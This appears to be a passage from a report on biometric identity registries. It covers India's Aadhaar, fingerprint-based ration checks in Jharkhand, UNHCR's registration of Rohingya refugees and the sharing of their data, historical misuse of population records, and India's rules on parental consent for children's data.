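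*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the 128 member states could not agree to negotiate a binding agreement. An all-night session ended shortly before five in the morning on 21 November without overcoming Russia's objections, according to *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had wanted a treaty within a year.

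States could not agree to start negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons, so an expert group will keep drafting rules until 2028 and recommend whether they should be binding, the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 reported in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). The group works by consensus, so one government can hold up a ban on targeting people, or a duty to build weapons that respond to a hospital's signal. The states that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997. But Russia, China and the United States never joined the landmine treaty, and a hospital's signal protects it only from armies that have agreed to make their weapons respond to it.

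## National and refugee identity systems: Aadhaar and the Rohingya registration

The Indian government built Aadhaar, its national identity system, to stop welfare fraud and give papers to people who had none. The Bangladeshi government and UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, registered Rohingya refugees to know who was in the camps and who should receive aid. Both registries hold fingerprints and iris scans of nearly everyone they are meant to cover, and neither was built to comply with an AI safety rule, so ordinary administration can lead to mass enrollment on its own. India is now about to use its registry to enforce a rule that protects children online.

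### How Aadhaar became hard to avoid

In 2009 India set up an agency, the UIDAI, to give every resident a 12-digit number called Aadhaar. Staff at an enrollment centre record each person's ten fingerprints, two irises and face, and software compares them with the records of everyone already enrolled so that nobody gets two numbers.

The Indian government gave two main reasons for Aadhaar. It believed that corrupt officials and shopkeepers were claiming benefits for "ghosts", meaning people who had died, had never existed or were on the list twice. It also said that many poor Indians had no document that a bank or welfare office would accept, so the UIDAI, the agency that runs Aadhaar, let them enroll if an approved "introducer" vouched for them. But in 2015 the agency disclosed that only about 219,000 of the first 835 million people to enroll, or 0.03%, had used an introducer. Almost everyone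 else already had proof of identity. An Aadhaar number may still have been more useful to them than a ration card or a voter card, but the lack of documents explains much less of the enrollment than the government suggested.

Enrollment in Aadhaar was officially voluntary, and in 2013 India's Supreme Court ordered that nobody should suffer for lacking a number. Parliament then passed the Aadhaar Act of 2016, which let the government require Aadhaar for welfare benefits. By 2017 officials were telling people to link their numbers to their tax records, bank accounts and mobile phones. People could still refuse to enroll, but they had to give up much of ordinary life to do so.

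The Supreme Court upheld most of the system in September 2018, by four votes to one. The government could keep requiring Aadhaar for welfare and income tax, but not for bank accounts, phones or school admission. The judges also struck down the provision that let private companies use the system, and ordered the UIDAI to delete records of identity checks after six months instead of five years.

The limit on companies soon weakened. In 2019 Parliament let banks and phone companies use Aadhaar with the customer's consent. In January 2026 S. Krishnan, the government's top technology official, explained that the government had since amended separate rules to let other private firms use Aadhaar too (India TV, *New Aadhaar app enables age verification on social media*, 2026).

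Aadhaar now has 1.34 billion active holders, about nine in ten Indians, who used it for 2.31 billion identity checks in November 2025, according to Biometric Update's *UIDAI tightens rules on Baal Aadhaar, updates biometrics for 10M schoolchildren*. At that volume, a 1% failure rate would mean about 23 million failed checks a month, though many people would succeed on a second try.

### Fingerprints for food in Jharkhand

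The best evidence on how such checks affect poor people comes from Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India where families buy heavily subsidised grain from licensed ration shops. From 2016 the state required a member of each household to put a finger on a scanner, which checked the print against Aadhaar, before the shopkeeper could hand over the month's grain.

Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, studied the change with a randomised experiment. They divided 132 sub-districts, home to about 15 million recipients, into 87 that introduced the scanners early and 45 that did so later. They surveyed several thousand households to measure leakage (mostly theft), the difference between what the government had shipped and what the families had received.

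The scanners alone did not reduce leakage. One likely reason is that a dishonest shopkeeper can still scan a real customer's finger, record a sale of 25 kilograms and hand over 20. But the requirement did cut rations by about 10% on average for the 23% of households that had not yet linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card.

In mid-2017 the state began using the scanner records to calculate how much unsold grain each shop should still have, and shipped it less. Leakage fell sharply, but so did the amount families received. In the early sub-districts, more than three-quarters of the reduction in shipments came from leakage and the rest from what households received. Presumably, some shopkeepers had sold the missing grain long before and passed the shortfall on to their customers. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because the state made the change everywhere at once.

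The state had also been cancelling the ration cards of supposed ghosts. The Wire reported that the researchers found close to 88% of the cancelled cards belonged to genuine households, or about seven for every ghost. By the threshold formula used earlier for age checks, cancelling those cards was worthwhile only if giving rations to a ghost did more than seven times as much harm as denying food to an entitled family, a ratio that seems hard to defend. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate recipients lost their benefits at some point during the reforms.

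Researchers dispute whether the reforms were worth it. Drèze et al., in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, called them "pain without gain" and argued that the short period of reduced shipments did not change that verdict. Muralidharan's team defended its view that corruption had fallen. Both sides agree that the fingerprint requirement by itself excluded people and did not stop theft, its official purpose.

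Biometric checks don't always have this effect. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar also studied biometric smartcards for pensioners and workers on a public employment scheme in Andhra Pradesh, and found that people got their money faster and less of it leaked, without any loss of access. Andhra Pradesh had kept a manual way to pay people who had no card or whose fingerprints failed. Jharkhand's default for people it couldn't verify was much harsher, and that difference probably matters more than scanner quality.

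### Registering the Rohingya

In 2017, more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, fled a military crackdown in Myanmar to Bangladesh. In June 2018, UNHCR and the Bangladeshi government jointly began registering them. Staff took fingerprints, iris scans and photographs, and asked about each family and the village it came from. Refugees over 12 received a "Smart Card", which they needed for food, health care and other services.

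The Bangladeshi government also used the data to carry out its agreement with Myanmar to send the refugees home eventually. Myanmar insisted on first checking that each person had lived there. By early 2021 Bangladesh had given Myanmar at least 830,000 names along with biometric and other data, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021). UNHCR said it had no part in drawing up the lists, but confirmed that from 2019 the lists included data from the joint registration, such as thumbprint images.

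Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 Rohingya refugees. Only one said a registration officer had asked whether Myanmar could have his data, and he did not think he could refuse and still get the card. The others had believed registration was only for the card, services and a headcount. Another man found on his way home that someone had ticked "yes" to data sharing on his receipt without asking him. The receipt was in English, which only three of the 24 could read. Twenty-one later learned that Myanmar had cleared them for return, and went into hiding in other camps because they feared Bangladesh would send them back by force.

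UNHCR replied that staff had asked separately about sharing data with Myanmar, confirmed each family's consent at least twice and explained that refusing would not affect aid. It said it shared the data because the Rohingya are stateless and have a right to return to their former home, and a record of where they lived helps to establish that right. UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that it had found no harm from the sharing, and Bangladesh had not forced anyone in the camps to go back.

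A sample of 24 people, most of whom Myanmar had already cleared, can't show how often staff failed to ask. But UNHCR has not said how many families refused, and the totals suggest very few did. Bangladesh was hosting about 880,000 Rohingya in 2021, so the lists covered about 94% of them. Refugees had protested in November 2018, partly because they feared Myanmar would get their data. Some of the names came from an earlier government registration, but it is still hard to believe that nearly everyone in such a worried population freely agreed. UNHCR staff had added to the confusion by saying on a camp radio show that the card was not connected to repatriation.

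In *The UN’s refugee data shame, and what needs to be done*, Rahman recalls warning in 2017 that governments could use the biometrics to push refugees back, and that refugees might think their aid depended on providing biometrics. Repatriation attempts in 2018 and 2019 returned nobody. By the end of July 2026, Myanmar had confirmed 308,797 people on the lists as former residents and accused another 4,241 of involvement in terrorism, according to a Reuters report published by Hiru News, *Myanmar confirms nearly 309,000 Rohingya in Bangladesh, says security issues delaying repatriation* (2026). The data sharing has helped a military-backed government compile a list of thousands of named suspects from the minority it drove out, though it has not so far led to the forced returns that people feared most.

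### Refusing the iris scan

For some refugees, aid came to depend on biometrics. UNHCR and the government extended their joint registration, which required fingerprints and iris scans from everyone aged five or over, to camps where between 300 and 400 families refused to take part. Many of these families had lived in Bangladesh since the early 1990s. The Diplomat's *UNHCR Defends Biometric Enrollment Push for Rohingya Refugees* (2025) reports that they lost their food and cooking fuel. They feared that their data could reach the Bangladeshi or Myanmar authorities, and objected that the new cards did not call them Rohingya.

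UNHCR said biometrics prevented fraud, made distribution efficient and helped keep donors' confidence when money was short. Those are real concerns, since a family that collects food twice leaves less for others. But these families had lived in the camps for decades, and UNHCR could presumably have checked their old papers by hand. Its own policy requires consent to be "freely given", which is hard to reconcile with cutting off a family's rice.

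More government bodies are also gaining access to the data. In March 2025 Bangladesh's Election Commission said that UNHCR had agreed to share the refugees' biometric data with it to stop Rohingya from obtaining Bangladeshi identity cards and passports, according to DigiBanglaTech's *UNHCR Grants Election Commission Access to Rohingya Biometric Database* (2025). UNHCR's *Frequently Asked Questions on Improved Data Processing Modalities* says that more agencies, including the foreign and home ministries, the passport office and the telecoms regulator, will see refugees' details and fingerprints through a new government database. UNHCR's *Privacy Notice* dates the change to 2026. Refugees who refuse may lose their registration and therefore their aid.

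The joint database covered 1,189,213 people in March 2026, according to UNHCR's *Quarterly Protection & Solutions Report* (2026). Refugees should benefit, because the government plans to let them buy SIM cards legally. UNHCR also says Bangladesh has promised not to pass the data to Myanmar. Still, this is function creep, because people enrolled to get food and protection, and officials will use the same fingerprints to keep them off the voter rolls.

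### Why people may want to be on a list

The Rohingya would not necessarily be safer if nobody had ever recorded them. The historians Simon Szreter and Keith Breckenridge, who edited *Registration and Recognition* (2012), argue that scholars have paid too much attention to registration as a tool of surveillance and too little to what registered people gained from it. Szreter's main example is England, where parishes had to record baptisms, marriages and burials from 1538. People used the registers to prove that they were heirs, and later that they belonged to a parish and could claim poor relief there. On this view, registration can give poor people a claim that the authorities find hard to deny.

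The United Nations has taken a similar position, and one of its development goals is to provide "legal identity for all, including birth registration" by 2030. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, estimated in 2024 that about 150 million children under five had no registered birth. A girl without a birth certificate may struggle to prove that she is too young to marry or to stand trial as an adult, so laws that protect children may do little for her. She would have the same difficulty with age checks that rely on official identity, including the EU's app.

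The Rohingya illustrate this argument because Myanmar effectively denies them citizenship under a 1982 law. Most now have no official document proving they come from Myanmar, which gives its government an easy reason to refuse them. A record of their home villages, held by an international agency, could one day be valuable evidence.

Myanmar's authorities kept household lists of the Rohingya, issued them special identity cards and recorded departures from their villages. They used these records to restrict a population whose rights they did not recognise. In Bangladesh, too, registration has brought the Rohingya fewer rights than it brought the English parishioners Szreter describes. The government calls them "forcibly displaced Myanmar nationals", a label that allows basic aid, and has not given most of them refugee status, according to EUAA's *Passport procedures for persons of Rohingya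 origin* (2026). The benefit of being registered therefore depends mostly on the rights that come with it, and on whether people can defend those rights in court or through elections.

### Population records in atrocities

Those rights can also disappear while the records remain. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (2001), by the statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson, collects cases in which governments used population data in human rights abuses. About 73% of Jews in the Netherlands died in the Holocaust, compared with about 40% in Belgium and 25% in France. Seltzer and Anderson think the thorough Dutch registry partly explains the difference. Other differences between the countries mattered too, including the form of the occupation and the chances of hiding or escaping, so nobody can say how many deaths were due to the registers.

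In Rwanda, identity cards stated whether the holder was Hutu or Tutsi, a practice that began under Belgian rule. During the 1994 genocide, killers at roadblocks used the cards to pick out Tutsi. Marking people this way requires no database or computer, and it was deadly because the cards showed the one category the killers cared about.

Records without names can also be dangerous. In 1942 the US Census Bureau gave the army counts of Japanese Americans in small areas, which helped it plan their removal to internment camps. The army didn't need names because it meant to remove everyone of Japanese descent, so the bureau could still say that it had not identified anyone. Seltzer and Anderson therefore recommend more than confidentiality, and suggest that in some cases the best safeguard is not to collect the sensitive information.

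Seltzer and Anderson selected cases that ended badly, so their study can't show how often population records lead to atrocities. Most countries have run censuses for generations without the records leading to atrocities. But a registry can outlast the government that created it, and the people who enroll can't know who will hold it in thirty years. In 2021, the Taliban inherited the records of Afghans who had enrolled much less than thirty years earlier.

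Aadhaar is safer than the Rwandan card in one respect, because the UIDAI does not record religion or caste. But this protection is limited, because names in India often suggest both, and an official could add either one by linking Aadhaar numbers to a database that records it.

### Checking parents to protect children

India's data protection law, passed in 2023, requires a company to get a parent's verifiable consent before it processes the personal data of anyone under 18. The rule covers online services in general, so it applies to chatbots as well as social media. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) explain how to comply. Suppose a girl wants to open an account and names her mother as her parent:

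1. The company lets the mother identify herself on its website or app.
2. If she already has an account there, the company can check whether it holds reliable details of her identity and age.
3. If not, she can provide details from an official source, or a "virtual token" that a government-approved body has linked to those details. She can do this through DigiLocker, a state service that stores people's official documents.
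4. Once the company has checked that she is an identifiable adult and obtained her consent, it can open the girl's account.

This part of the rules takes effect on 13 May 2027, according to *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock* (Sharma, 2026). Violating the duties towards children can cost a company up to 2 billion rupees, or a little over $20 million.

The check establishes that the mother is an adult, but not that she is the girl's mother, so an older cousin could pass as her. It also depends on the girl admitting her age, and a girl who says she is 19 never triggers it. In all four of the ministry's examples, the child or parent tells the company that the user is a child, as Biometric Update's *Draft Indian data protection rules set vague age assurance, consent requirements* noted when the ministry published the draft.

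Closing either gap would require more identification. To catch children who lie about their age, a company would have to check every user's age. Experts feared this when the draft appeared, according to Agrawal (2025) in the Hindustan Times. To confirm that an adult is a child's parent, the company would need a record of families. Storyboard18's *Guardian Verification for Children’s Data Under DPDP May Involve Apaar IDs* reports that officials have considered using India's new registry of student IDs for this.

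Unlike the EU app's proof of age, the token can't be anonymous. India's rules require the parent to be "identifiable if required" under any Indian law, so someone has to be able to connect the token to a name. The technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, has said that tokens will be temporary and disappear after one use. But the issuer will still have the identity behind each one, and the rules also require companies to keep personal data, and logs of how they used it, for at least a year. An investigator who asked in time could probably find out which adult had approved a child's account.

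Aadhaar itself can reveal less than this. The UIDAI's new app lets people share only selected, digitally signed facts, such as being over 18, and the company checking them does not store the Aadhaar number, according to the Press Information Bureau's *New Aadhaar App dedicated to the nation* (2026). Krishnan presented it as a way to check ages under the data protection law "without oversharing the data". By mid-February 2026 people had downloaded it almost 14 million times, a large number for three weeks but equal to only about 1% of Aadhaar holders. Hotels and government offices have generally taken paper copies, although the law forbids private companies to store them, as The Hindu's *UIDAI launches new Aadhaar app* (2026) points out.

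Aadhaar had existed for well over a decade before the consent rule, which gives the registry a new use and parents one more reason to enrol. Aadhaar became necessary in roughly the same way, through a series of separate requirements that each seemed reasonable on its own. The rule could also create new records, such as logs of parents' approvals, and perhaps a database linking children to parents if the government decides that the present check is too easy to cheat.

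Existing identity systems also shape safety rules. When critics asked in January 2025 how companies could verify parents, Vaishnaw answered that India was lucky to already have Aadhaar and its digital payment system. A government without such a registry would have found the same rule much harder to write. Australia, which has no compulsory identity card, told platforms to offer an alternative to official ID.

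The chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka proposed in early 2026 to ban under-16s from social media, and a draft state policy suggested that people sign up for accounts with Aadhaar (South First, *Karnataka proposes Aadhaar-based curbs on under-16s’ digital use*, 2026). Experts called this a serious mistake. Neighbouring Andhra Pradesh was considering "age tokens" from DigiLocker (South First, *Karnataka drafts Aadhaar-based digital use policy for students without tech input*, 2026). Both would use records the state already has, but a platform could learn from a token only that someone is old enough, while an Aadhaar sign-up could tie every account in Karnataka to a named person.
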